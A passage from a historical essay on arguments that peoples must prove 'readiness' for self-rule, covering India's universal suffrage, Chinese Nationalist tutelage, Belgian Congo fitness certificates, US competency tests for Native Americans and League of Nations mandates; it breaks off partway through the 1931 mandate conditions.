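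Dufferin had also warned that one class might dominate another, but Ambedkar did not conclude that the British should stay to arbitrate. At an earlier session of the conference, in 1930, he had asked whether British rule had won untouchables the right to draw water from the village well. They still lacked that right after more than a century of British rule in much of the country. In Sultan's account, he also rejected the hope, which he associated with Jawaharlal Nehru, that such conflicts would fade as India developed. He wanted political institutions that accommodated them.

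### Votes for everyone

Ambedkar also opposed literacy tests for voters. In a 1929 report for a British commission on India's constitution, he argued that people who could not read were not necessarily unintelligent, and that denying them the vote because nobody had taught them would also take away their best means of getting schools. Mill would have provided the schools first, but Ambedkar thought a government that did not need these people's votes would be slow to educate them.

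The constitution of 1950, whose drafting committee Ambedkar chaired, gave the vote to nearly all citizens aged twenty-one or over. Yet the assembly that adopted it was rather unrepresentative, a body of the kind that Dufferin had complained about. Provincial legislatures had chosen most of its members, and only a minority of adults had been able to vote for those legislatures.

It did this when most Indians were still illiterate, so the country would not have qualified for self-government if literacy had been the condition. The 1951 census found that about 18% of Indians could read and write, roughly 27% of men and 9% of women.

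In *India's Founding Moment* (2020), the legal scholar Madhav Khosla explains why India's founders did not treat readiness as a condition for self-government. The imperial argument assumed that a people must already have certain qualities before it can govern itself. The founders, as Khosla reads them, thought that politics had helped make Indians what they were and could also change them, so people would become democratic citizens by living under democratic institutions. To support this change, they wrote a long constitution that spelled out rules older democracies left to custom, built a strong central state to weaken the hold of local power, and tried to have the state represent people as individuals more than as members of fixed communities.

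The founders did not claim that Indians were ready for democracy. According to Sultan, Ambedkar told his audience after submitting the draft constitution that they were still not a people fit for it. He agreed with much of the imperialists' assessment of Indians but rejected their conclusion that Indians should wait.

India's first general election ran from October 1951 to February 1952. About 173 million people were on the rolls, and about 45% of them voted. Parties used picture symbols so that people who could not read could find their candidate. Officials struck some 2.8 million women off the rolls because the women had registered only as somebody's wife or daughter and would not give their own names.

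Turnout shows that tens of millions of people were willing and able to vote, but not how well they chose. Later elections are better evidence of that. In 1975 Indira Gandhi, the prime minister, jailed her opponents, censored the press and postponed the next election. When she held one in 1977, voters removed her, although most Indians still could not read. Mill had feared that a people like this would elect tyrants and would not defend its assembly.

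India's record therefore refutes the collective claim that a poor, divided and largely illiterate society cannot sustain an elected parliament, but it does not prove that India could have done so in 1888. By 1951 India had had sixty more years of newspapers, provincial elections and mass protest, and a defender of Dufferin could say that gradual preparation had worked. That defender would then have to explain why Pakistan, which had been under the same rule, held no direct national election until 1970. The comparison also means that a country cannot count on universal suffrage succeeding just because it succeeded next door.

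The survival of elections also does not show that the vote did what Ambedkar hoped. Governments were slow to build schools, and caste discrimination outlasted the laws against it. In 2021 V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden that rates democracies, downgraded India to an "electoral autocracy". About three-quarters of Indians could read by then, so the downgrade is weak evidence for Dufferin's view.

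## China under party tutelage, 1928 to 1947

The Nationalist Party said its own countrymen were not ready for self-government, and it ruled China as their tutor for nineteen years. Comparing its rule with British rule in India helps to separate the faults of foreign rule from faults that any guardian of a people might have.

The party's founder, Sun Yat-sen (1866–1925), became the first president of the Chinese republic in January 1912. He soon gave up the post to Yuan Shikai, a general who ruled as a dictator and tried to make himself emperor. After Yuan died in 1916, regional commanders divided the country among themselves. Sun blamed this partly on China having gone straight from monarchy to a republic without a period of training.

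### The infant and the regent

In *A Program of National Reconstruction* (1918), Sun divided the revolution into three stages. In the first, an army would rule by martial law while it destroyed the old order, along with opium and the keeping of slave girls. In the second, political tutelage, a revolutionary government would teach people to run their own districts. In the third, an elected government would take over under a constitution. Three years after the fighting ended in a district, its people would elect their own officers. Six years after the whole country became stable, each district that had achieved self-government would elect one member of an assembly to adopt the constitution.

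Sun admitted that the Chinese people were "deficient in knowledge" and said that several thousand years of absolute monarchy had poisoned them. Yuan's supporters also thought the people ignorant and concluded that they were unfit for a republic. Sun replied that it would be absurd to keep a boy out of school because he could not read. He said that China needed a republic "just as a boy needs school", and that a schoolboy needs good teachers.

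Elsewhere in the book he compared the citizens, the new masters of the republic, to a newborn infant, and the revolutionary party to its mother, who had to feed and educate it until it came of age and then hand the government back. He also compared the party to Yi Yin and the Duke of Zhou, ministers who, according to Chinese tradition, had governed for kings not yet able to rule. Mill's despot was also supposed to make himself unnecessary, but a regent is more accountable because he governs in the name of a boy who is already king.

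Sun could not have made a universal claim about the Chinese without disqualifying himself. Tutelage presupposes that some members of a people are competent enough to teach the rest, which is also the point of the group-heterogeneity objection. His claim was statistical, and he thought the defect was curable. In the preface, published in English in Sun's *Memoirs of a Chinese Revolutionary*, he denied that the Chinese were incapable of rebuilding their country and said they simply did not know how. But if thousands of years of monarchy had poisoned everybody, the revolutionaries were presumably affected too.

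### A test for every county

In April 1924 Sun signed his last plan, the 25-article *Programme of National Reconstruction*, better known as the Fundamentals of National Reconstruction. Once order returned to a province, the government would send officials who had passed an examination to help each county prepare for self-government. The county had to complete a census and a land survey, organise an efficient police force and build roads throughout its territory. Its people had to learn to use four rights: electing officials, recalling them, proposing laws (initiative) and voting on laws directly (referendum). They also had to pledge to carry out the principles of the revolution. Then they could elect their own magistrate and lawmakers.

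When every county in a province had qualified, the province would enter the constitutional stage. When more than half the provinces had done so, a national congress would adopt a constitution and the country would hold an election. The government would resign three months later.

Judging each county separately partly answers the group-heterogeneity objection. Suppose, with invented figures, that two counties have equal populations, that 80% of adults in one and 20% in the other are fit to vote, and that a population qualifies at 60%. If officials judge the counties together, the average is 50%, so neither qualifies, and half of all adults are fit to vote but cannot. If officials judge them separately, the first county qualifies. The only fit adults still excluded are those in the second county, a tenth of all adults, although the unfit fifth of the first county can now vote too. Judging the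 counties separately changes nothing if each is half fit and half unfit.

China had about 1,900 counties, averaging more than 200,000 people each, so a schoolteacher and her illiterate neighbours would still pass or fail together. But people have to choose a magistrate as a group, and somebody has to decide who belongs to that group. A county is a better unit for this than a country of more than 400 million.

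A greater weakness was that most of the conditions measured the work of officials, so a county full of capable people would fail if its magistrate never finished the census. The pledge measured loyalty, and a well-informed monarchist could not honestly have taken it. Only the training in the four rights had much to do with the people's competence, and Sun did not say how to test it.

The 1924 plan also made the route from county to constitution fragile, because a single county that failed to qualify could hold up its whole province. A province had about 70 counties on average. If each had a 95% chance of qualifying by a certain date, independently of the others, the chance that all 70 would qualify was under 3%. The 1918 plan would have avoided this problem by letting whichever counties were ready elect the assembly that adopted the constitution.

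### Six years that became nineteen

By 1928 the Nationalist army under Chiang Kai-shek had brought most of China under one government, and that October the party began the period of tutelage. The party's congress would exercise the people's political powers on their behalf, and its Central Executive Committee would do so between congresses. In June 1929 the party set the length of this period at six years, ending in 1935, as Liu Li-hui (劉麗慧, 2006) recounts in *抗戰前以黨訓政邁向制憲史實之研究*, a history of the party's progress towards a constitution.

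The party also set conditions for individuals. Yang's lecture notes on tutelage, *國民政府的訓政體制*, quote a resolution of March 1929 under which people would enjoy the rights of citizens only after they had obeyed and supported the party, sworn to follow Sun's principles, trained in the four rights and worked to complete local self-government. Much of this apparent test of individuals was a test of obedience.

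Progress in the counties was mostly on paper. By the end of 1933 officials had divided them into 6,875 districts and more than 121,000 townships, according to Liu's earlier study, *訓政建國時期政治制度建設之研究* (2005). County self-government was due by the end of 1934, but when the party reviewed its work in November 1935, no county was fully self-governing. Several provinces where the government was fighting the Communists had suspended self-government and introduced *baojia*, a system that made groups of households answer for each other's conduct, and other provinces copied them. People were meant to be learning to oversee their magistrate, but *baojia* taught them to monitor their neighbours. Beiping (now Beijing) was the only city that had an elected council under the new law, and the council lasted a year.

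The constitution was late too. In December 1932 the party planned an assembly for March 1935 to adopt one. After long arguments over the draft, it moved the assembly to November 1936, and then to November 1937 because the election of delegates was unfinished. Japan launched a full-scale invasion in July 1937, before the assembly was due to meet.

The party's 1935 congress had said that trouble at home and abroad had taken all its energy and left no time for tutelage. Liu, who is sympathetic to the party, largely accepts this, and adds famine and shortages of money and trained staff. But Liu also says that until 1937 the fighting was regional and the government controlled enough of the country to proceed step by step, and that many local officials had little enthusiasm for self-government. The Japanese invasion was a good reason to postpone a national election, but it does not explain why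 no county had qualified two years earlier. Hwang (1997), in *Narrating a Political Tutelage for China, 1905–1935*, argues that historians have put too much blame on warlords, Communists and Japan, and that contradictions in the idea of tutelage also helped to defeat it.

An assembly finally adopted a constitution on 25 December 1946, and it took effect a year later, according to the Taiwan Politics Database's *The ROC Constitution*. Even then, as Liu acknowledges, no province had met Sun's condition that all its counties be self-governing. The party had stopped requiring this, and by then it was fighting a civil war against the Communists, who had boycotted the assembly. The party lost the mainland in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan, where it kept martial law in force until 1987.

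### Who should train the tutors

The best-known Chinese critic of tutelage was Hu Shi, a philosopher who had studied at Columbia University and never joined the party. In *Failure of Law in Nationalist China* (1929), he noted that a new decree forbade any person or corporate body to violate another's person, liberty or property, but placed no limits on the government. Within two weeks of the decree, soldiers in the northern town of Tangshan had flogged a merchant named Yang Jen-pu, whom they accused of buying arms from deserters. They released him only after the town's merchants closed their shops in protest. In March, a few weeks before the decree, a Shanghai official had proposed that courts should convict anyone whom a provincial branch of the party certified as a counter-revolutionary. Hu wrote a letter questioning the proposal, but the censor stopped newspapers from printing it.

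Hu wanted a provisional constitution that would bind the head of the government and a colonel alike. He pointed out that Sun's plans of 1906 and 1923 had promised such a law and limited how long the second stage could last. The 1924 text included neither, and Hu feared that people who read nothing else by Sun would think tutelage could continue indefinitely. He treated the omissions as accidental. The party could hardly insist on following the text exactly, because in 1928 it had set up five branches of government that Sun had reserved for the constitutional stage.

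In another article that year, Hu argued that the rulers needed training as much as the people did. The people had to learn to live as citizens under a constitution, and officials had to learn to govern under one. Neither could learn this without a constitution to practise with.

Liu's figures support his view of the officials. Between 1931 and 1937 the branch of government that investigated misconduct brought 841 cases against 1,443 officials. Liu reports that more than half of them were magistrates and other county staff, who should have been doing the teaching. In the same years 3,999 people passed the civil service examinations, about two for each county, although Sun had required every official to pass one. Liu concedes that when tutelage began, the government was no more able to govern than the people were to exercise their political rights.

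The Ministry of Education reprimanded Hu, who had asked for a law that would restrain the party. After rival Nationalists rebelled and made the same demand, the party adopted a provisional constitution in 1931, but it gave its own Central Executive Committee the power to interpret the document.

### Kindergarten and graduate school

After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, some Chinese intellectuals began to argue openly for dictatorship. Hu debated them in *Independent Critic*, a weekly he had helped found. In 1933 he called democracy a kindergarten form of government, well suited to training people with little political experience. He argued that voters needed only to have common sense and occasionally vote yes or no. He compared modern dictatorship to graduate school because it needed an exceptional leader and many experts, and he saw no person, party or class in China that could run one.

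Sun had argued similarly against the monarchists, saying that a boy needs school precisely because he cannot read. Hu turned this reasoning against Sun's own party, arguing that if a people's inexperience is a reason for them to start practising self-government, it is a poor reason to let somebody else govern them in the meantime.

The geologist Ting Wen-chiang replied that democracy had worked best in the countries with the most political experience, while less experienced ones such as Russia, Italy and Germany had abandoned it. This is a fair objection to the word "kindergarten", but it does not show that people can gain the experience without practising democracy. Britain gained much of its experience by holding elections, so inexperience alone is not a reason to withhold them.

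Ting also observed that at least three-quarters of Chinese people could not read. He granted that China lacked the conditions for a good dictatorship too, including a ruler who put the nation's interests first and knew how to use experts. He called dictatorship only less impossible than democracy. Voters who choose badly can try again at the next election, but Ting had no comparable remedy for a dictator who turned out to lack these qualities.

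The historian Tsiang Ting-fu made a stronger case. He argued that England under the Tudors and France under the Bourbons had needed strong monarchs to turn them into nations before they could have useful revolutions. In his view, China was still a collection of territories under rival commanders, and one large dictator would have to remove the small ones. Mill had said much the same about villages that felt no connection with each other. Hu answered that civil wars had failed to unite the country, and that a national parliament would give people in the provinces a reason to care about the centre. He was probably too hopeful, since he had no way to make a general with his own army obey a parliament. But Tsiang's argument justifies disarming the generals, not tutelage, because a government strong enough to collect taxes in a county can also hold an election there.

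Taiwan's later history partly supports both Sun and Hu. Voters there began electing county magistrates in 1950, while the party kept national power. They first elected a full legislature in 1992 and a president in 1996. Sun's admirers can argue that local elections prepared people for national ones, as he had planned, while Hu's supporters can argue that people learned by voting and had to wait four decades to apply what they learned in full national elections.

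### When the guardian is a compatriot

Nationalist rule in China avoided some of the faults of British rule in India because the rulers belonged to the people they ruled. Nationalist officials did not send their salaries overseas, and they would have to live in whatever state they built. They still misunderstood peasants, but they did not need to learn Chinese as adults. It was also easier for a pupil to become a tutor, since a Chinese lawyer could apply to join the party, while no examination could have made Behari Lal Gupta a European.

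But Hu had to accept the party's doctrine, or pretend to. He had more education than most of the officials who censored him, and he remained a ward because he disagreed with them. His exclusion was less cruel than exclusion by race, since he could have ended it by giving in, but rewarding agreement is a strange way to train citizens who will one day have to vote governments out.

A native ruler can also make an argument that a foreign one cannot. The party said it was exercising the people's powers for them, so it could accuse its critics of betraying the nation. Under British rule, an Indian who attacked the viceroy risked prison for sedition, but many other Indians would have thought him a patriot.

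Other faults do not depend on the ruler's nationality. Like the British in India, the Nationalists decided when their own power should end. Their case was worse in one way, because they had set conditions that only their own officials could meet. The longer those officials neglected the censuses and the training, the longer the party could stay in power. The party could hardly cite the people's lack of training as a reason to keep ruling if its own officials had failed to train them.

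## Certificates of fitness in the Belgian Congo and the United States

A ruler who thinks most of a people unfit can examine its members individually and exempt those who pass. This should answer the objection that members of a group differ from one another. Britain used a similar method to fill government posts through the Indian Civil Service examinations. Belgium and the United States used individual tests more widely, to decide which of the people under their guardianship could live under European law or own land outright.

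By 1959 the Belgians had exempted fewer than 2,000 applicants in a colony of about 13 million people. American officials issued more than 32,000 land titles between 1906 and 1920. Many recipients had not asked for a title or had tried to refuse it, and a large share of the new owners lost their land.

### Earning a card in the Congo

The Belgian Congo had one set of laws for Europeans and another for Africans, who could face flogging, forced labour and a night curfew in the towns. The colonial government justified this by saying that Africans were less civilised. The Belgians called educated Congolese *évolués*, French for "evolved ones". Most were clerks, teachers and medical assistants who had been to mission schools. After the Second World War, they asked for exemption from the laws for Africans, arguing that they had become civilised. The government offered to assess whether they had.

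The Belgian Congo's certificates began with the civic merit card of 1948, which Tödt describes in *The Lumumba Generation* (2021). African residents aged 21 or over could apply if they were monogamous and had kept a clean criminal record for five years. Applicants who could not read needed references from an employer, and women needed proof that they had attended a school of household management. Applicants also had to show "a sincere desire to attain a higher level of civilization", a phrase that district committees had to interpret. Under the decree, each committee included a public prosecutor, a colonial official and two Congolese cardholders.

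The committee in Kivu, in the east, drew up a questionnaire about what music the applicant played at home, whether he used the library, whether his children had been born in a hospital and whether his furniture matched his income. An official also visited the house. One medical assistant had a tidy living room, but the inspector found grime and leftover food in the kitchen and noted that the man's wife was not taking a housekeeping course. Another applicant's cushions and curtains earned high praise, but the committee turned him down because he had a child with a mistress. A clerk named Jacques K. had good school reports, a church wedding and, in the committee's view, an impeccable private life. The committee told him to try again in two years because he looked down on uneducated people, although the card existed to set its holders apart from them.

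Registration (in French, *immatriculation*) was harder to get. Under a decree of May 1952, a court decided whether an applicant's education and way of life fitted him for the rights and duties of European civil law. Officials published his name and gave the public two months to object. He and his wife then answered questions in court. Patrice Lumumba, a post office clerk who became the country's first prime minister in 1960, applied in August 1952. He recalled that one question was whether a wife would run to her aunts after a quarrel. The court rejected him, and he won on appeal two years after applying. The court costs came to about half a month's pay for a clerk.

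The rewards were modest. Officials could no longer flog a cardholder, but within three years the government had abolished flogging for everyone. Cardholders were also exempt from the curfew and could take disputes to a European judge. From 1952 cardholders and registered people came under the same criminal law as Europeans, and later they could watch uncensored films and, in several provinces, drink wine. Registered families also came under European civil law, and their children could attend European schools, according to Tödt's *Colonial Masters of Ceremony* (2025). Neither status brought equal pay or a vote, though Europeans in the colony could not vote either.

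| | Civic merit card | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | District committee | Court |
| Who gained the status | The holder | The holder, his wife and their children |
| Applications that succeeded | About a third | 176 of 378 in the five years with figures |
| Total by January 1959 | 1,557 | 217 |

A holder could also lose the card. One medical assistant, Patrice S., lost his after an anonymous letter accused him of having two lovers and the police caught him out after curfew, slightly drunk, on New Year's Eve. He had just heard that he would receive the card, but it did not yet exempt him from the curfew. No European in the Congo risked losing his legal standing for drinking. Patrice S. got his card back in 1952.

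### Why so few passed

The two statuses covered 2,325 people, including wives and children, or less than 0.02% of the population. The évolués, who numbered more than 100,000 by the mid-1950s, are a fairer comparison, and Tödt finds that only about 2% of them gained either status.

Strict examiners were only part of the reason. Tödt estimates that fewer than 5,000 people ever applied for the card and fewer than 500 for registration. Many évolués thought the benefits were not worth the trouble. The governor general discouraged Congolese priests, the most highly educated group in the colony, from applying, arguing that it would humiliate them. He also limited the number of cards he sent out, so fitness alone did not decide who received one. In 1950 he refused a request for 150 more from Katanga, the mining province where settlers were most hostile to the scheme.

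Other empires had similar statuses, and similarly few people held them. Portugal's 1950 census counted about 30,000 Africans in Angola as "assimilated", out of some four million, and fewer than 5,000 in Mozambique, out of nearly six million. In Algeria, where Muslims had to give up Islamic family law to become full French citizens, only about 2,400 did so between 1865 and 1915.

The Belgian tests had sincere defenders. Antoine Sohier, the jurist who led the commission on registration, had proposed full legal equality for a small assimilated group. He told the évolués that the door was open and it was up to them to walk through it. Officials in the Colonial Ministry thought strict tests would help the évolués, because settlers would have no excuse to despise cardholders whom nobody could fault. Many Congolese writers agreed. Antoine-Roger Bolamba, who edited the government's magazine for évolués,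 wanted the card to separate "the genuine from the false".

Settler leaders objected to the whole policy, not only to unworthy individuals, so proof of an applicant's fitness was unlikely to satisfy them. Oscar Defawe, president of the settlers' federation, said that assimilating the évolués would bring "the tyranny of a small minority", which is close to what Lord Dufferin had said about the Indian National Congress. The settlers' lobbying helped to reduce Sohier's plan from full equality to equality in civil and criminal law. Europeans continued to insult people who held the card, and one disappointed Congolese writer called it a sham.

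### Wards of the United States

The United States treated Native Americans as its wards, a status John Elk wanted to leave. Elk was born on a reservation but had left his tribe and lived in Omaha, Nebraska. When he tried to register to vote, the registrar, Charles Wilkins, refused because Elk was an Indian and therefore, he said, not a citizen. In *Elk v. Wilkins* (1884), as Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism* summarises it, the Supreme Court sided with Wilkins by seven votes to two. It held that Elk had not been subject to American jurisdiction at birth and had not been naturalised since.

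Justice Horace Gray wrote that whether any Indians were advanced enough to leave their "state of pupilage" was "a question to be decided by the nation whose wards they are", as quoted in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *This Day in Supreme Court History*. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, relying on the debates over the Civil Rights Act of 1866. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Supreme Court says tax-paying Indians can’t vote*, the Act was meant to cover Indians who paid taxes and lived in "civilized society". The government had given Elk no test to take, and on Gray's view he could not make himself a citizen by leaving his tribe, even if he was readier to vote than most of his neighbours in Omaha.

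Three years later Congress passed the Dawes Act, which made citizens of Indians who had left their tribes and taken up "civilized" life. It also let the government divide reservations into individual plots called allotments. The government kept legal title to each plot in trust for 25 years. The holder could live on the land and farm it but could not freely sell or mortgage it, and local governments could not tax it. As the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* explains, other homesteaders owned their land outright, while the act treated Indians as "incompetent" to handle theirs. The rule applied to every holder alike, but it did keep speculators from talking families out of their farms and counties from seizing the land for unpaid taxes.

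The Burke Act of 1906 added an individual test. It let the secretary of the interior end the trust early for anyone he judged competent to manage their own affairs. That person became a citizen and received a fee patent, which is a deed of full ownership. They could then sell or mortgage their land and had to pay tax on it.

At first the Indian Office, the federal agency in charge, dealt mostly with people who had applied. McMillen (2025) reports in *I Didn’t Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* that the office approved nearly all of them in 1907 and 1908, and then found that 60% of those with fee patents had lost their land. The office tightened its rules, and the number of applications it refused rose from 68 to 836 in a year.

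Cato Sells, the commissioner of Indian affairs from 1913, admitted in 1920 that a large percentage of new owners soon disposed of their land, often for too little, and that many were left homeless. Losing land is not always a sign of incompetence, since many white homesteaders also sold theirs and some Indian owners may have had good reasons to sell.

In 1912 the government's agent at Crow Creek, South Dakota, thought that an Indian who applied to own his trust land outright had shown good evidence of incompetence, because he could already make the same use of the land without paying tax on it. This was an exaggeration, since a capable farmer might need ownership to get a mortgage for machinery. But the agent saw that a competent person could sensibly prefer to keep the trust, a possibility his superiors largely ignored.

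### Fifteen minutes with a commissioner

Franklin Lane, who became secretary of the interior in 1913, wanted to release competent Indians faster. In April 1915 he sent out a competency commission, and he later added others. McDonnell describes their work in *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920* (1981). Two experienced officials, James McLaughlin and Frank Thackery, went through the list of residents with the local superintendent, questioned people and visited their homes. They looked mainly at whether people were literate and could support themselves. These criteria were more relevant to running a farm than the music and table covers that interested the Belgians.

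The examinations were often hasty. John Wise, another commissioner, usually decided a case in fifteen to thirty minutes and sometimes heard more than twenty in a day. He did not require the people he examined to have any education. The Indian Office kept no record of what happened to people after they received their titles, so he could not find out how often he was wrong.

Lane devised a ceremony for the new owners. Each man shot an arrow to mark the end of his Indian life, put his hands on a plough and received a purse to remind him to save. The first ceremony took place in May 1916 on the Yankton reservation in South Dakota. Before it, Lane discovered that many of those due to receive titles had already agreed to sell their land. He removed 25 names and handed out about 200 titles. McLaughlin was disappointed at the sales but thought the sellers would have to hustle for a living and would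 be stronger for it.

Some examiners did report that people were not ready. O. M. McPherson interviewed about 500 Kiowas in Oklahoma, and only twelve signed applications. He recommended waiting nine or ten years, noting that few adults spoke English and that most of the men had long hair. Lane had already told him to submit the names of competent people who refused to apply, calling them "the very ones we should be sure to get".

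Local superintendents issued far more titles than the commissions, though the commissions drew most of the attention. By the end of 1917, according to McMillen, the superintendents had issued 13,545 and the commissions 1,824. Some superintendents were corrupt. At the Otoe agency in Oklahoma, the superintendent and his clerk worked with a land dealer to get about two dozen people to apply. They filled in the forms, vouched for the applicants' competence and charged them a fee.

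### Competent by blood

In April 1917 Sells largely stopped examining people. Under his new policy, every Indian with half Indian "blood" or less would automatically receive a fee patent. Those with more than half still had to be found competent, as did students who had finished school and reached 21.

The usual objection to judging people by their group is that a group judged incompetent can contain competent members. Sells's rule made the opposite error by treating an indebted man who could not read a contract as competent because he had a white father. The statistical claim behind the rule may have been true, since people with a white parent were probably more likely to speak English, but officials could have tested the man himself by asking him to read a contract.

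The Indian Office issued more than 17,000 patents from 1917 to 1920, over half of all those issued since 1906. It forced about 10,000 of them on people who had not consented, including soldiers serving in the First World War and pupils away at boarding school, who could not object because they did not know about the patents. The agent at Round Valley in California kept the plan secret because he expected people to be upset.

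Other people objected without success. Rush Roberts, president of the Pawnee Tribal Council, told a commission through an interpreter that he could not read, write or speak English and did not want a patent. McDonnell records that he received one anyway, and that few Pawnees still had their land after the commission finished. Tsomah, a Kiowa woman who signed her statement with a thumbprint, said in 1928, "I didn't want to be turned loose by the Government." She had no money for the taxes and had to sell her land.

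On the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho, agent Morton Colgrove sent in a list of people he considered ready. He wrote that one man was "fully capable of caring for himself and should be forced to do so". Colgrove regarded refusing a title as a sign of competence, and he was probably right, since the people who refused understood what taxes would do to them. But he overruled the man's judgment, even though someone competent to manage his land is also competent to decide whether to give up its tax exemption.

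The 32,000 titles covered 4.2 million acres. Without proper records, it is hard to say how much of this land the owners lost, but local losses were heavy. On the Omaha reservation in Nebraska, where an earlier commission had given titles in 1909 to people who protested or knew no English, McMillen reports that the tribe lost 95% of its land. Nationally, according to the campaign site Project 1492, Native Americans lost about two-thirds of their land between 1887 and 1934. Competency tests caused only part of that loss, since the Indian Land Tenure Foundation attributes 60 million acres to the transfer of "surplus" land that remained after the government divided the reservations.

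### Proving that one had refused

Three Coeur d'Alene landholders, Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe, rejected their fee patents and refused to pay the taxes. They pointed out that their trust patents promised 25 years without tax. A later agent, H. D. Lawshe, replied that if every Indian in the United States met in council for a year, it would not change the law.

Government lawyers disagreed. The Interior Department's solicitor sided with Antelope and his friends, but a Justice Department official worried that requiring consent "would subject the Interior Department to the will of the Indian". In *United States v. Benewah County* (1923), a federal appeals court ruled that ownership had not passed to people who had never applied for it and had plainly refused it.

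The ruling should have helped thousands of others, but the Indian Office made each of them prove that they had not consented. Charles Burke, who had written the 1906 act and was now commissioner, treated accepting a patent as applying for one, and taking out a mortgage as accepting the patent. Many people had mortgaged their land to pay the taxes they were disputing. Hattie Clifford, of the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota, had signed a receipt for her patent only because her neighbours said that anyone who refused would lose the land.

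Congress passed laws in 1927 and 1931 that let people apply to cancel their patents, but only for land they still owned. Officials cancelled about 470, less than 5% of the number they had forced on people. In 1931 Burke's successor, C. J. Rhoads, conceded that the government had issued about 10,000 patents without legal authority. He blamed the loss of land partly on the Indians' "incompetence or indifference", although his office had given them the land on the ground that they were competent.

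The policy had serious defenders with some good arguments. Francis Leupp, the commissioner when the Burke Act passed, said it would free Indians from "the shackles of wardship". The Indian Rights Association, a reform group, called for a competency commission in 1914 because it believed that Indians would succeed as independent citizens if given the chance. Sells promised lower public spending and more self-respect for the Indian. Some critics also accused the Indian Office of keeping competent people under guardianship to ensure its own survival. That is a sensible worry about any guardian, as the Chinese Nationalists' nineteen years of tutelage show. But it supports letting people leave guardianship when they want to, whereas Homer Snyder, who chaired the House committee on Indian affairs, wanted competent Indians declared competent whether or not they wanted to be.

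### Who controls the test

The Congo gives some support to the view that examining people is wrong in itself. Officials there inspected bedrooms and kitchens before deciding whether a man could walk home after dark. No sensible theory makes freedom from flogging depend on competence, so no test of competence could have been a fair way to grant it. The right remedy was to abolish flogging for everybody, as the government soon did. Similarly, the United States Congress made all Native Americans citizens in 1924 without examining any of them, and provided that this would not affect their property. Lane's ceremony had joined citizenship to the end of the trust, although the two could be separated.

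Selling a farm is different, because a person who misunderstands the contract can be ruined. Some check on competence seems defensible there, and the results of 1907 and 1908, when officials approved almost everyone who asked, show the danger of having none. The fault seems to have been in what each test measured, how officials used the result and what they stood to lose by a mistake, not in testing itself.

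In the Congo, a committee faced no consequences for wrongly refusing a clerk, but it could expect an outcry from settlers if it admitted an embarrassing candidate. In the United States, a commissioner faced no consequences for wrongly releasing a farmer, but his superiors in Washington might accuse him of obstruction if he held people back. Releases also gave counties more taxpayers and land buyers more farms. In both countries, examiners very often made the mistake that was safer for them, and the people they examined were harmed by it.

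The burden of proof also mattered, but moving it to the government would not have been enough. A Congolese applicant had to prove that he was civilised. Under Sells's policy, the government presumed that many Indians were competent, much as English law now presumes that patients are. But an English patient can refuse an operation, while Tsomah could not refuse her patent. A better rule would have kept her land in trust until she asked for the patent, required an official who turned her down to show that she did not understand the risks, and let her change her mind before the patent took effect.

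Giving the decision to people with nothing at stake might also have helped. Lumumba and the Coeur d'Alene landholders won on appeal after local judges had ruled against them. But Lumumba waited two years and Antelope about seven, and few people in their position could find a lawyer.

Adding examiners from the group itself is a limited safeguard. District commissioners usually proposed the first Congolese members of the committees in the Congo, and these men received their own cards without the usual examination. Because the card was a rare distinction, they also had a reason to keep it rare. When the committee discussed Jacques K., its two Congolese members spoke first and both opposed him, while a Belgian doctor and the local prosecutor defended him.

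Even a perfect test could not have settled the largest question in the Congo, which was how long Belgium would stay. A registered Congolese could sue in a European court and send his daughter to a European school, but he had no say in that decision. It applied to the whole colony, so the Belgians could not have made it by inspecting one household at a time.

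## Grading peoples for independence, from League mandates to Kosovo

Any test of whether a colony is ready for independence has to assess the country as a whole. International organisations have attempted this at least twice. In 1931 the League of Nations set conditions for ending foreign rule, and in 2002 the United Nations set its own for Kosovo. In 1960 the UN General Assembly had declared that being unprepared was no reason to delay a people's independence.

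In their tests, the League and the UN judged whole societies, as Mill had judged India, but they at least wrote down what a society would have to show to prove them wrong.

### Three classes of territory

At the end of the First World War, the victors held Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. The American president, Woodrow Wilson, opposed annexing these territories, but South Africa, Australia and New Zealand wanted to keep the ones their troops had occupied. As a compromise, the victors agreed to govern the territories as "mandatories" on behalf of the new League of Nations. Article 22 of the League's Covenant describes the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves", calls their well-being "a sacred trust of civilisation" and puts them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations". The terms of each mandate depended partly on "the stage of the development of the people"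 and partly on geography and economic conditions. There were three classes of mandate, which officials came to call A, B and C.

| Class | Reason given in Article 22 | Terms | Some territories, with year of independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Had nearly reached nationhood | Provisional recognition, with a mandatory to advise | Iraq 1932, Lebanon 1943, Syria 1946 |
| B | "At such a stage" that they needed a ruler | Mandatory governs, with bans on abuses such as the slave trade | Tanganyika 1961, Rwanda 1962 |
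| C | Small, remote, thinly populated or close to the mandatory | Mandatory governs as part of its own territory | Western Samoa 1962, Nauru 1968, South West Africa (Namibia) 1990 |

Allied leaders settled this scheme in Paris in January 1919 without examining any of the peoples concerned. The South African general Jan Smuts, whose pamphlet had supplied much of the plan, had wanted to exclude the German colonies. His only evidence was his claim that the people living there were barbarians who could not possibly govern themselves.

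The wishes of the former Ottoman communities were supposed to be "a principal consideration" in the choice of mandatory. In the summer of 1919, Wilson sent two Americans, Henry King and Charles Crane, to ask them what they wanted. King and Crane collected more than 1,800 petitions and reported that most people in Syria wanted independence and strongly opposed French rule, but the Allies gave Syria to France the next year.

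The reasons for placing peoples in class C had little to do with their ability. A small population on a remote island may be harder to defend, but it is not obviously worse at governing itself and may find it easier. By the late 1920s most Western Samoans supported the Mau, a movement for self-government that had its own uniformed police. The League had no procedure for moving a people to a higher class.

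The victors also graded only the subjects of the empires they had defeated. Africans in Tanganyika, a former German colony, had an official stage of development and a commission in Geneva to monitor it. Their neighbours in British Kenya, some of whom spoke the same languages, had neither.

### Five conditions

Article 22 placed class A communities under a mandatory power until they were "able to stand alone", but its drafters did not explain how to judge when that was. The question became urgent in 1929, when Britain announced that it would recommend Iraq for League membership in 1932 without further conditions. Only after this announcement, the Permanent Mandates Commission wrote general conditions for ending any mandate, at the request of the League's Council.

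The Commission consisted of experts, many of them former colonial officials, who read the mandatories' annual reports. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) record its answer. A territory had to have:

1. a settled government, and an administration that could keep essential services running;
2. the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
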